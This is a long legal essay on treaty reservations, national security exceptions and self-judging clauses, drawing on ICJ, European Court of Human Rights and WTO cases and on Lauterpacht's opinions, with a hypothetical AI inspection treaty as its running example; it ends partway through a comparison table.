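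A serious argument for the general reservation is that a government cannot foresee every conflict between a long treaty and a constitution that its courts are still interpreting. If it lists only the conflicts it knows of, it may miss one that later arises, and other parties can block a later addition. But A could reduce this risk without claiming priority for its whole constitution. It could limit the reservation to the inspection article, tie it to the constitution as it stood at ratification and undertake to offer another form of access if a court blocks a visit. A might reply that the general wording is harmless because conflicts are unlikely, but then A would give up little by narrowing it.

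An invalid reservation remains invalid even if other states accept it. The International Law Commission explained in 2010 that a silent state takes no position on validity, and that a tribunal may still examine a reservation to which nobody objected. The 2010 draft made one exception, if the depositary (the office that keeps the treaty's records) had expressly warned every party about the reservation and none had objected, but the Commission left this exception out of the final Guide.

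### The dispute over severance

Suppose that a tribunal finds A's general reservation invalid. What is A's position then? The Vienna Convention does not settle the matter. The United States proposed an amendment in 1968 that would have stopped states from accepting prohibited reservations, but it disappeared in the drafting committee, and the records do not explain why. There are three candidates:

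- A is a party to the whole treaty without its reservation, which is severance;
- A is not a party at all;
- A is a party, but the provisions it reserved against do not apply to it.

The argument for severance has three premises. The first is that an invalid reservation has no legal effect. The second is that A did two things on joining, ratifying the treaty and attaching a condition, and that the ratification can remain valid without the condition. The third is that A would rather be a party without the reservation than not be a party at all. If all three hold, A's own ratification commits it to the whole treaty.

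The Human Rights Committee relied on this reasoning in General Comment 24, its 1994 statement on reservations to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It concluded that an unacceptable reservation "will generally be severable", meaning that the Covenant would bind the state without the reservation. The Committee called this the "normal consequence", which implies that there can be exceptions.

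The European Court of Human Rights had already severed a reservation in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos over an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that she had not had a hearing before a proper court. Switzerland relied on a declaration it had made about the right to a fair trial. The Court treated the declaration as a reservation and found it invalid, partly because Switzerland had not supplied the required statement of the law concerned. It held that Switzerland was undoubtedly still a party, and noted that Switzerland regarded itself as one whether or not the declaration was valid. Severance was therefore easy to justify in *Belilos*, because the third premise was not in dispute.

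*Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) was a harder case, in which Titina Loizidou complained that Turkish forces were keeping her from her property in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted the jurisdiction of the European Commission of Human Rights in 1987 and of the Court in 1990, but with territorial limits, and it argued that its acceptance could not stand without them. The Court found the limits invalid and severed them. It reasoned that other parties had consistently accepted jurisdiction without conditions, so Turkey must have known that the validity of its limits was doubtful. Several governments had protested about the 1987 declaration, and Turkey had still filed a similar one in 1990. In the Court's view, Turkey had therefore taken the risk that the limits would be held invalid and the acceptance would remain in force. Later statements by its representatives could not undo its "basic — albeit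 qualified — intention" to accept jurisdiction. The Court also relied on the Convention's special character as a system for protecting individuals, which other treaties may lack.

The United States, Britain and France rejected the Human Rights Committee's approach. The International Law Commission found that they did not dispute the first premise. France disputed the second, arguing that reservations are conditions a state attaches to its consent, so an invalid condition invalidates the consent, and the state is not a party. The United States likewise regarded a reservation as an essential part of a state's consent. Britain thought it hardly feasible to hold a state to obligations it had expressly refused, and believed severance would have to remove the reservation together with the parts of the treaty it covered.

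The older authorities support France's position. The League's rule voided the signature along with the reservation, and in 1951 the International Court of Justice held that a state that made an incompatible reservation was not a party to the treaty. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *Habemus guidam*, a commentary on the Guide, describes this as apparently the prevailing view in common-law countries. But it can defeat a state's wishes, since a drafting mistake could exclude a state that valued the treaty far more than its reservation.

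Britain's solution is the weakest of the three. A state that makes an invalid reservation would get the same result as if it were valid, so the limits in article 19 would have no consequence for that state. The International Law Commission objected that this let invalid reservations in "through the back door". Britain had also taken a different position itself in 1957, when it in effect severed reservations that several Eastern European states had made to the Geneva Conventions. It rejected the reservations, still regarded those states as parties and announced that it would treat any use of the reservations as a breach.

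More recent practice, mostly European, also favours severance. El Salvador accepted the UN disability convention only to the extent that it did not conflict with the Salvadoran constitution. Sweden replied that the reservation was void and that the convention applied between the two states in its entirety. In 2010 five European states took much the same position on an American reservation to a protocol on incendiary weapons, so the practice extends beyond human rights treaties. The Commission noted that reserving states generally do not contest such objections in principle. Their silence is weak evidence that they agree, because ignoring an objection usually has no consequences for them.

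The disagreement is largely about what the state would have done without its reservation, and who has to prove it. If the state would have joined anyway, severing the reservation respects its consent and gives the other parties the treaty they agreed to. If it would have stayed out, severance imposes duties that it refused.

### What the 2011 presumption changes

The Commission made severance the default. Under guideline 4.5.3, the author of an invalid reservation is presumed to be in the treaty without the reservation, unless it has expressed a contrary intention or such an intention is otherwise established. According to a United Nations record of a 2010 debate, the Commission based the duty to perform the whole treaty on the reservation's nullity and its author's intention, not on an objecting state's opinion. Sweden's objection therefore could not by itself hold El Salvador to the full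 convention. The approach does not depend on a special rule for human rights treaties, so it could apply to an AI agreement.

The presumption contains an element of new law. According to the International Law Commission's record of a 2010 meeting, one member, Georg Nolte, pointed out that the draft commentary itself acknowledged this.

The Commission also moved closer to its critics' position in the final text. Under the 2010 draft, readers were to infer the state's intention from the reservation's wording, the state's statements on joining, its later conduct, other parties' reactions and the treaty itself. The final version adds that the state may declare "at any time" that it does not intend to be bound without its reservation. This departs from *Loizidou*, where Turkey's later statements came too late to count.

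Suppose A insists that its reservation was a condition of joining. It might point out that its parliament approved ratification only with the reservation, as the US Senate did with the Genocide Convention. Under guideline 4.5.3, the other parties cannot then hold A to the whole treaty. But the reservation remains void, so A must either perform the whole treaty or cease to be a party. This respects both senses of consent, because A is not bound by duties it refused and the others need not accept a partner whose terms defeat the treaty.

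The timing is less satisfactory, because A could enjoy the benefits of membership for years and declare its reservation essential only when inspectors arrive. A party that withdraws from a treaty usually has to give advance notice, but guideline 4.5.3 requires none and does not specify what A owed in the meantime. If a monitoring body has found the reservation invalid, the guideline recommends that the state declare its intention within twelve months, but this does not apply where no such body exists.

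A can also avoid the choice by maintaining that its reservation is valid. Other parties or a monitoring body may disagree, but under the Guide the body's assessment has no more legal force than the document containing it. Only a tribunal with power to bind A can settle the question. A state that wants its constitution to prevail may well also refuse to give a tribunal that power, as the United States did with its other reservation to the Genocide Convention.

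Negotiators can make a state choose earlier between withdrawing its reservation and staying out of the treaty. A 1970 European agreement on the working conditions of road transport crews, which the International Law Commission cites, permits certain reservations and sets a procedure for any others. The depositary sends the reservation to the existing parties, which have six months to oppose it. If any party does, the new state must withdraw the reservation, or its ratification has no effect.

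## How courts have read national security exceptions

If the inspection treaty had contained a security exception, State A could have relied on it without making a reservation. All twelve parties would have negotiated the exception and any of them could use it, so the others could not object to its inclusion. If A then turned inspectors away under the exception, it would be claiming to comply with the treaty. The dispute would be about whether A met the exception's conditions and who may decide that.

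### "Necessary" and "it considers necessary"

Some exceptions permit measures that are "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. Others permit measures that the party itself considers necessary. The best-known example of the second kind is article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first panel to interpret the article set out its text in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). GATT does not stop a party from doing what "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action falls under one of three headings:

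- it relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or their source materials;
- it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that supplies a military establishment;
- the party takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A separate paragraph lets a party withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A similar paragraph in an inspection treaty could be as important as the right to refuse a visit.

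The words "it considers" clearly let a state judge something for itself. That might be only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, the state also judges whether there is a war or an emergency, which would make the whole clause self-judging.

### Four cases at the International Court of Justice

Three of the Court's four main cases involved the plainer word "necessary", and the United States was the respondent in all three.

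In the early 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan harbours and attacked ports and oil installations, and in May 1985 it banned trade with Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, partly under a 1956 commercial treaty with the United States. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice contrasted the treaty's exception for "necessary" measures with GATT's wording and held that it was not for the United States alone to judge what was necessary. The Court found that the exception did not cover the mining or the attacks. It did not cover the embargo either, because the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years and the Court had no evidence that they had become a threat to essential American security interests in May 1985. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings before the judgment, which may have weakened its case. It later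 vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and it kept the embargo until Nicaraguan voters replaced their government in 1990. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation the following year.

*Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned a 1955 treaty with Iran that contained the same exception. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after attacks on shipping that the United States blamed on Iran. The Court again assessed necessity for itself. Because the United States had used armed force, the Court applied the rules on self-defence. It found that the US attacks did not meet those rules, so the exception did not cover them. Iran still lost the case and the United States owed no reparation, because the treaty protected commerce between the two countries and there was no oil trade between them from those platforms at the time of the attacks.

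Iran was more successful in *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), under the same treaty. The United States had frozen Iranian state assets and let victims of terrorism collect court awards from Iranian companies. The Court allowed the United States some discretion over what its security required, but would not accept a bare assertion that the freezing order was necessary. It found several breaches and ordered compensation, although it had no jurisdiction over the largest claim, which concerned about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. The United States had given notice in 2018 that it was ending the treaty, so the ruling could not restrict its later sanctions.

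The fourth case concerned a self-judging clause. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file on the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse legal assistance if it considered the request likely to harm its sovereignty, its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the Court held that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith and for reasons that the treaty recognised. This is good-faith review, a limited check on whether a state is relying on a self-judging clause honestly and plausibly.

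France passed this test, but it breached another article, which required reasons for any refusal, because it had never properly told Djibouti why the judge had refused. The Court held that its finding of a breach was a sufficient remedy, since the reasons had become public during the case. France did not have to hand over the file.

### The WTO panels' two-step test

No panel interpreted article XXI for more than seventy years. The first ruling came in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. In 2014 and 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries. It banned many of these goods from crossing its territory and made the rest detour through Belarus. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine its measures once it had invoked article XXI.

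The WTO panel rejected this argument and applied a two-step test. It first decided for itself whether the measures fell under one of the three headings. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to military interests or interests in maintaining law and public order.

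Russia had given few details of the emergency. It put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about a neighbouring country that had unrest near the border and had lost control of it, with refugees crossing over, and said there was information it could not disclose. It then pointed to a Ukrainian trade report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found this sufficient, noting that the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict and that several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered it irrelevant which state was responsible for the situation.

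The second step was a good-faith review. A state must describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and it must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Its measures must also meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility", which means they cannot be so remote from the emergency that it is implausible the state took them to protect those interests. If the state meets both requirements, it alone judges whether the measures are necessary.

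Ukraine argued that Russia was really retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel thought this explained only part of Russia's conduct, because the agreement was connected to the events that led to the emergency. Russia won the dispute. Ukraine did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the panel's report in April 2019, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *WTO confirms decision of arbitrators on transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia* (2019).

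The result shows that a state in an armed conflict can meet the test easily, even if it started the conflict. But a measure can still fail the second step if it has nothing to do with the emergency, as a 2020 case against Saudi Arabia showed. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing the channels of beIN, a Qatari sports network, to Saudi viewers. Saudi measures made it hard for beIN to hire local lawyers, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has an almost identical exception.

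In *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel accepted that there was an emergency. It upheld the national security defence for keeping Qataris away from Saudi lawyers, which was a plausible part of a policy of ending all contact with Qatar. It rejected the defence for letting commercial pirates operate because this was not a plausible part of that policy, particularly as the pirates also harmed rights holders from other countries. Saudi Arabia appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear the appeal. The two countries restored relations in 2021. The WTO panel in a later case recorded that Qatar agreed in April 2022 to end the dispute and not to seek adoption of the report.

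### The 2022 rulings against the United States

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security, and later doubled the steel duty for Turkey. It exempted steel from Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged the duties.

The United States maintained that no panel could review its security claims, but it also answered the panels' questions about what the emergency was. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a post on the international trade law blog IELP, traces how the US definitions developed during 2020. In February the United States said that essential security included "commercial or trade relations", and in September it said that an emergency could arise from economic contact between nations. Under these definitions almost any serious trade problem could qualify,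 which the 2019 panel had tried to rule out.

Much of the American evidence concerned excess capacity in the global steel industry. In China's case, a WTO panel (2022) noted that G7 leaders had called for action on the problem in 2018, but in a communiqué that covered many other subjects. It was not persuaded that the effect on international relations was serious enough to amount to an emergency. The defence therefore failed at the first step, and the panel recommended that the United States bring its duties into line with GATT. The other three complainants won their cases the same day.

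Twelve days later, the United States lost a second case, over the labelling of goods from Hong Kong. In 2020 it had decided that Hong Kong was no longer sufficiently autonomous from mainland China, and had required goods made there to be labelled "China". Another WTO panel (2022) found that this treated Hong Kong's products less favourably than those of other places. The panel accepted that the United States and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but held that the situation had not reached a "threshold of requisite gravity" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). This was probably the closer call of the two, since the American concern was at least about a foreign government's conduct rather than the price of a commodity.

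The United States rejected all five reports. It said it did not intend to remove the metal duties, according to FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*. Fortune's *WTO tells US goods from Hong Kong are not made in China* (2022) quotes the US trade office as saying of the labels that "we will not cede our judgment". In January 2023 the United States appealed all five reports to the Appellate Body, which was not functioning because the United States had been blocking new appointments. The WTO cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so none of the five has become binding. In 2025 the United States raised its steel and aluminium duties to 50% for most countries.

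### The American argument and the panels' answer

The United States set out its position at length in Norway's steel case. The *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, first argues from grammar that the phrase "which it considers necessary" opens a clause that runs to the end of each of the three headings. On this reading, the state judges everything in that clause, including whether there is an emergency. If a panel decided part of it, the clause would no longer permit the action that the state considers necessary.

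Other provisions support this reading. GATT's general exceptions, which cover health and public morals among other things, permit measures that are "necessary" and omit "it considers". One provision of the WTO's dispute rules allows a complaint to proceed where a party "considers" something to be the case and a panel "determines" that it is. Negotiators evidently knew how to require a panel's agreement when they wanted it, although those rules date from 1994 and are weak evidence of what governments meant in 1947. The paragraph on withholding information also supports this reading, because it would be strange to let a state keep its reasons secret and then rule against it for failing to prove them.

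The argument is strongest on what other states get in return. Under GATT, a party can bring a "non-violation" complaint that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it had reason to expect. If the complaint succeeds, the injured party may be able to withdraw trade concessions of its own. During the drafting in 1947, Australia worried about the breadth of the security exception and lifted its reservation to it only after the American delegate confirmed that such redress would be available. A working party repeated in 1948 that security measures would be "entirely consistent" with the treaty but could still give rise to such a complaint. The American view therefore accommodates both senses of consent, because a state judges its own security and its partners can restore the balance of concessions, without a tribunal having to decide whether a government's fears are justified.

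The 2019 panel conceded that the words and grammar of article XXI could bear the American reading. Its main objection was that the three headings exist to limit a state's discretion, which they cannot do if the state alone decides whether they apply. It added that the wholly self-judging reading would make a state's obligations depend on the "mere expression of the unilateral will" of that state. This resembles the British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht's argument that a duty each state judges for itself is not a legal duty. The United States replied in Norway's case that the headings can guide a state acting in good faith even if no tribunal reviews its conclusion. That is true of a conscientious government, but other governments cannot tell whether it is acting in good faith.

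Both sides rely on the drafting history. A Dutch delegate feared "a very big loophole". The American delegate answered that the drafters had avoided a general exception for security measures because it would "permit anything under the sun", and that the exception for war or emergency was limited mainly by time. This supports the panels, because others can check a time limit. The 2019 panel also relied on minutes of the American delegation's private meetings, where those who wanted some outside review had won a vote. The United States objected that internal papers are not part of a treaty's negotiating history. It was probably right, since the other governments had not seen them when they agreed to the text.

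The American delegate's assurance to Australia helps the United States less than it first appears to. The delegate said that nobody could claim a security measure violated the treaty, but described the measure as one "not in conflict with the terms" of the security article. This seems to assume that the measure actually falls within those terms, and so leaves open who decides whether it does.

The panels' reading of the three headings is better, and the two sides disagree less about the rest than their rhetoric suggests. The panels already leave necessity to the state and ask very little about its interests. They insist on deciding only whether one of the headings applies, such as war or an emergency, and that is usually public knowledge.

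### The dispute in 2026

The appeals from 2023 are still pending, and the debate has moved from panel rulings to proposals for interpreting the exceptions. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions, under which states harmed by a security measure would bring non-violation complaints. The Trump administration made a similar proposal in March 2026. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reproduces the text. Each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances is present, and a panel could only "note the invocation".

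According to the 2026 text, litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires. The American response to the 2022 rulings is some evidence for this. But the passage making this argument does not mention non-violation complaints, and the IELP Blog asks whether the administration still regards them as the proper remedy. If it does not, other members would give up judicial review and get nothing in return.

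The proposal is unlikely to succeed soon. An authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, and in practice the WTO tries to decide by consensus. The American reading has had little open support. The United States was the only member to back Russia in the transit case, according to *WTO report on Russia-Ukraine transit and national security disputes* (Dreyer, 2019). *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the United States as "largely alone". The United States answers that many members took a similar view when their own security measures were questioned. Wider talks on WTO reform continued in October 2026, but Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) was pessimistic about them.

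WTO members that favour review by panels may support it less when they want to use the exception themselves. In the transit case, the European Union argued that panels should interpret the term "essential security interests". In March 2026, the European Parliament cited GATT article XXI to justify a trade deal that gives the United States better terms than other WTO members receive. IELP Blog's *European Parliament Cites GATT Article XXI as Justification for Trade Deal* (2026) calls this a "dangerous road" and doubts that a panel would accept the defence.

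### What changes if there is no compulsory tribunal

In all these cases the state relying on the exception had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction in some form. The treaties with Nicaragua and Iran sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. France agreed to answer Djibouti's claim after Djibouti had filed it. WTO members accept panels when they join. But many treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, have no compulsory tribunal.

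The legal limits on a security exception still apply under such a treaty. State A must perform the treaty in good faith, and it would breach the treaty by falsely claiming that a commercial data centre is vital to its defence. But if State B accuses A of making a false claim and A denies it, nobody can issue a binding decision on the dispute.

GATT's early history is somewhat reassuring because restraint was common for decades, even though review was never really compulsory. Before 1989, a government could block the creation of a panel to hear a complaint against it. Yet the 2019 panel found that, in a significant majority of cases, states invoking the emergency clause were dealing with armed conflict or an acute international crisis. The chairman of a 1947 drafting meeting had hoped for such restraint, saying that the "atmosphere" inside the planned trade organisation would be the only efficient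 guarantee against abuse. There were exceptions, such as in 1975, when Sweden restricted shoe imports, claiming that it needed to keep its own factories in case of war. Alan Sykes, writing in Freedom Frequency's *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System*, thinks GATT mostly got dispute settlement right by relying on flexibility and diplomacy.

This may not carry over to an AI treaty. A government that abused the trade exception could expect others to use it against its exports in return, and everyone could see the tariff. But a government that used a security claim to hide one prohibited training run might gain a great deal, and its partners might never find out.

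The choice between "necessary" and "it considers necessary" matters even without a tribunal, because it affects what B can credibly allege. If the treaty uses "necessary", B can argue from the known facts that A did not need to close the site. If it uses "it considers necessary", B has to show that A does not believe its own claim or that the claim is implausible, and A will hold most of the evidence. Retaliation is also legally riskier for B under this wording, since countermeasures are lawful only in response to an actual breach.

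The cases suggest some ways to compensate for the lack of a tribunal. Conditions that outsiders can check are more useful than general references to security. The 2019 panel used UN resolutions and sanctions to establish that there was an emergency, although Russia disclosed almost nothing. An inspection treaty could similarly allow refusal only at sites that a party had declared military before anyone asked to visit. A duty to give reasons is also useful, because the other party can usually tell whether it has received reasons without seeing any secrets. This was the only duty that France breached in the Djibouti case.

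The non-violation complaint is a less promising model. Under it, B could be entitled to close an equivalent site to inspectors whenever A closes one, without proving a breach. That would restore the balance between them and might discourage A from making weak claims. But trade concessions mainly benefit the states that exchange them, whereas inspections are meant to reduce a danger to everyone. If B closes a site in response to A, the other ten parties face two uninspected data centres instead of one.

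## Whether a duty that each state judges for itself is a duty at all

Suppose the inspection treaty let State A refuse any visit that A considered harmful to its security, and made A's opinion final. According to an argument Hersch Lauterpacht made in 1957, A would not have promised to admit inspectors. Lauterpacht was then a judge at the International Court of Justice, where France was suing Norway over old bonds.

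### The French reservation that Norway used

Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two of its state banks sold bonds in France and other countries. France maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold value. A Norwegian law of 1923 allowed debtors to offer banknotes at their nominal value instead, and to postpone payment if the creditor refused them. France sued in 1955, after thirty years of diplomatic correspondence.

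Both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance under article 36(2) of its Statute, known as the Optional Clause. A state that does so may be sued by any other state that has accepted the same obligation. France had excluded disputes about matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction as understood by" the French government. Norway had made no such reservation, but both acceptances were subject to reciprocity. Norway mainly argued that the case concerned only Norwegian law, but said it would rely on France's reservation if there was any doubt about that.

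In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice accepted, by twelve votes to three, Norway's argument that it could rely on the reservation in France's declaration. The Court had jurisdiction only where the two states' declarations overlapped, so Norway could exclude whatever it understood to be a national matter, just as France could have done if Norway had sued. The Court did not decide whether the reservation was valid, because neither side had challenged it.

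### Lauterpacht's argument

Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but because he thought France's whole declaration was void. One of his two reasons was specific to the Court. Article 36(6) of its Statute lets the Court settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, and France had reserved that decision for itself. His other reason was more general and has four steps:

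1. A legal duty must be able to bind the state that owes it even when that state no longer wants to comply.
2. A duty cannot do this if the state that owes it has the final say on whether it exists and how far it extends.
3. France had the final say over practically every dispute that another state might bring against it.
4. France had therefore accepted no legal duty to appear before the Court.

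Lauterpacht found support for the first two steps in contract law. The French Civil Code voided an obligation that depended on the debtor's will, and a leading American treatise took a similar view. French courts had even refused to enforce contracts to buy goods at a price to be agreed later. Courts in some other countries uphold such contracts by setting reasonable terms, but the Court had no power to do that under France's reservation.

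The third step depends on how much the reservation covered. Governments do most things on their own territory and under their own laws, so they can describe tariffs, immigration or the treatment of foreigners as national matters without obvious dishonesty. Lauterpacht thought a state might be able to describe even a territorial dispute this way. In 1955 Argentina had refused to let the Court decide a dispute over Antarctic territory, partly because Britain's own acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded questions within its exclusive jurisdiction.

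He also considered severance, which would have meant deleting the words "as understood by the Government of the French Republic" and keeping the rest. He rejected it because France would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without those words. India and South Africa had cancelled earlier acceptances to add similar wording.

### The Connally amendment and Interhandel

France had taken the substance of its wording from the United States. When the US Senate consented to the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Senator Tom Connally of Texas proposed those words, and the Senate added them by 51 votes to 12 after debating whether they were compatible with the Court's Statute. By 1957 Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia had similar reservations, and Britain had just excluded any question that, in its own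 opinion, affected its national security.

The Connally amendment came before the Court in a dispute over shares in General Aniline and Film, an American company. The United States had seized almost all the shares in 1942 on the ground that the German company I.G. Farben owned or controlled General Aniline. Interhandel, a Swiss company, claimed the shares, and Switzerland maintained that Interhandel had cut its ties with I.G. Farben in 1940. Switzerland sued the United States in October 1957. One of the United States' objections was that it had determined the sale of the shares to be a domestic matter.

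In the *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)* (1959), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Switzerland's claim was inadmissible because Interhandel had not finished its case in the American courts. The US Supreme Court had revived that case twelve days after Switzerland sued. By ten votes to five, the judges found it unnecessary to rule on the United States' own determination that the matter fell within its domestic jurisdiction.

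*Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1959) held that the Court had to deal with the reservation first, because without a valid declaration it had no power to decide anything else. The United States had stressed its restraint in invoking the reservation only for the sale of the shares, not their seizure. Lauterpacht gave this little weight because Switzerland wanted the shares back and a sale would make that impossible. *Separate Opinion of Sir Percy Spender* also held that if the reservation was invalid, the whole American declaration was void. The Court had still not settled the point when the United States ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction in the 1980s.

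### From jurisdiction to other duties

These cases concerned only a duty to appear before a court. Lauterpacht's argument from article 36(6) does not apply to a duty to admit inspectors, because that article protects only the Court's power to decide whether it has jurisdiction. His general argument might apply, since he took it from the law that governs all contracts.

A clause that lets a state judge its own compliance threatens the duty if it makes that state's opinion final, whether or not there is a court. Many treaties have no compulsory tribunal, so each party in practice judges its own compliance, yet nobody doubts that these treaties impose duties. Lauterpacht's explanation was that their text fixes the duty, and that neither party has a right to decide its meaning for the other. If State A says it has complied with an ordinary inspection article and State B says it has not, one of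 them is wrong, even if no court ever decides which, whereas A could not be wrong if the article made its opinion final.

Accepting a court's jurisdiction and joining an inspection treaty also differ in how much remains after the exception. Accepting jurisdiction is essentially a single promise, to appear when sued, so an exception that covers almost every lawsuit leaves very little of it. An inspection treaty would probably also require parties to declare their data centres and report large training runs. A self-judging exception limited to the inspection article would leave those duties intact, but one that began "nothing in this treaty" could affect them all.

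Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, classify clauses on derogating from a duty separately from clauses on a tribunal's jurisdiction. Schill (2011), in *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement*, asks whether a self-judging clause removes a tribunal's jurisdiction or only changes its standard of review. In the Djibouti case, the International Court of Justice treated the clause as changing only the standard of review. Lauterpacht's argument is weaker against a clause read this way, because the state's opinion is not completely final.

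### Good faith, reasons, reciprocity and informed partners

Norway itself accepted that a state must use such a reservation in good faith. It said that invoking the reservation in a case that plainly did not involve a national matter would be an abuse of right, and that the Court could still act. Basdevant (1957), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant*, took this to mean that Norway wanted the Court to check its claim.

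Judge John Read took a similar position in his dissent, published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1957). He noted that the reservation covered what a government "understood", not what it pretended or declared that it understood. In his view, the Court should decide whether the circumstances made that understanding reasonably possible and, if they did, accept the government's conclusion. Norway failed this test because it had already spent 134 pages of one pleading on questions of international law. The trade panels' plausibility test is based on much the same idea.

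Lauterpacht also said, in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, that good faith preserved the obligation. By 1957 he had changed his mind and held that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if an impartial body can decide whether the state has kept it, and the governments that made these reservations had denied the Court that power. He added that bad faith would be almost impossible to prove on a subject as broad as national jurisdiction.

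His first point is hard to reconcile with his defence of treaties that have no court. If A's duty to admit inspectors can bind it without a tribunal, so can its duty to be honest about why it refuses them. The second point is stronger, but how strong depends on what the clause covers. In 1959 Lauterpacht conceded that a court might be able to review a government's use of a reservation for matters that the government itself determines to have arisen in hostilities, if it applied the reservation to an event in undisturbed peacetime. A state's essential security is harder for outsiders to judge than the existence of a war, but probably easier than "national jurisdiction", which could include almost anything.

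States can also word treaties to avoid good-faith review. *Self-Judgment in International Law*, a Cambridge thesis, describes how some states have responded to such review by insisting in newer treaties that they have the right to decide authoritatively how the law applies. Lauterpacht's argument is much harder to answer if a clause expressly denies everyone else the right to question a state's honesty.

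A duty to give reasons, like the one France breached in the Djibouti case, can survive even then, because A does not fulfil it merely by having an opinion. But if only that duty survives, A is bound to explain itself, which is much less than being bound to open its data centres. The Optional Clause did not impose even a duty to give reasons, and Lauterpacht observed that Norway had asserted its national jurisdiction "in the minimum of words".

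Reciprocity lets other states use a self-judging clause against the state that wrote it, as France found out before it dropped the wording from its declaration in 1959. The United States sued Bulgaria for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board in 1955, but abandoned the case in 1960 after Bulgaria invoked the United States' own self-judging clause, the Connally amendment. Lauterpacht called this effect the only legal sanction that such a reservation carried. However, a state with excellent reasons not to refuse is still free to do so. Reciprocity also extends the freedom to refuse to other states. Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction without a self-judging clause, but was able to rely on France's.

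Perhaps the most serious reply is that informed states may agree to a weak bargain if they want one. The majority in *Norwegian Loans* relied on this idea in treating the French reservation as part of the parties' "common will". Lauterpacht agreed that governments may limit their commitments to the "barest minimum", but insisted that the Court must decide whether that minimum applies. Few governments seem to have wanted to keep that decision for themselves. In a United Nations survey of more than two hundred treaties on settling disputes, Lauterpacht found perhaps six that let a party decide for itself whether a dispute had to go to a tribunal.

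B knew about the clause, so it cannot claim that A deceived it, but B's knowledge does not create a duty for A. If a company signs a contract to deliver goods only when it feels like it, both parties know the terms, but the company does not have to deliver anything.

### No consent or very little

A critic of A's self-judging clause might mean that A never consented to a duty, or that it consented to a very small one. If A never accepted the inspection duty, it is not bound by it and has no good claim to inspect the others. On Lauterpacht's view, France and the United States likewise could neither sue nor be sued under their declarations. If A accepted a very small duty, it owes that much and keeps its rights as a party. B can then press for better wording or stay out of the treaty, but it cannot say that A's consent was void merely because the bargain was poor.

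Lauterpacht wrote that France's reservation reduced the element of obligation "to a vanishing point", and concluded that there was no obligation. But a tiny duty is still a duty, so his conclusion follows only if the reservation left no duty at all. If bad faith could count as a breach, France had accepted some obligation, which is why he insisted that the Court could not review even bad faith.

His worry about poor bargains is still reasonable. He noted that a state can gain prestige by claiming to support judicial settlement while keeping its freedom of action. A party to an inspection treaty could do the same.

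### Testing three clauses

One way to separate the two complaints is to ask whether A could ever breach the clause. Suppose the treaty requires each party to admit inspectors, with one of these exceptions:

- "except where its constitution, as interpreted by its own authorities, forbids entry";
- "except where it refuses entry in an action which it considers necessary for its essential security";
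- "except where refusal is necessary for its essential security, as found by a panel".

The table applies them to three refusals. It assumes that the second clause is open to good-faith review, at least in principle.

| A's refusal | "As interpreted by its own authorities" | "Which it considers necessary" | "Necessary, as found by a panel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses only because visits are expensive, and says so | Breach | Breach | Breach |
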